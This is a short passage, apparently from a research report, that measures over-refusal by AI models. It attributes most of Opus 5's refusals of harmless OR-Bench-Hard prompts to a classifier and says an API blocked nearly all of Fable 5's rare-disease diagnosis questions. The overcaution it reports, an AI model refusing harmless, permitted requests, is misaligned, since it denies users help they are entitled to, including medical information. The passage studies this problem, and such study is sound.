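Training a model to refuse less does not prevent refusals that come from a classifier. In Jordan's results, the classifier was responsible for 73.7% of Opus 5's refusals on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Even if Anthropic trained the model never to refuse a harmless prompt, 17.4% of these prompts would still be refused.

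An assistant that refuses everything is perfectly consistent, so any consistency score needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests that the assistant answers. In the biomedical study, Fable 5 gave only six answers on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, because the API blocked nearly every question.
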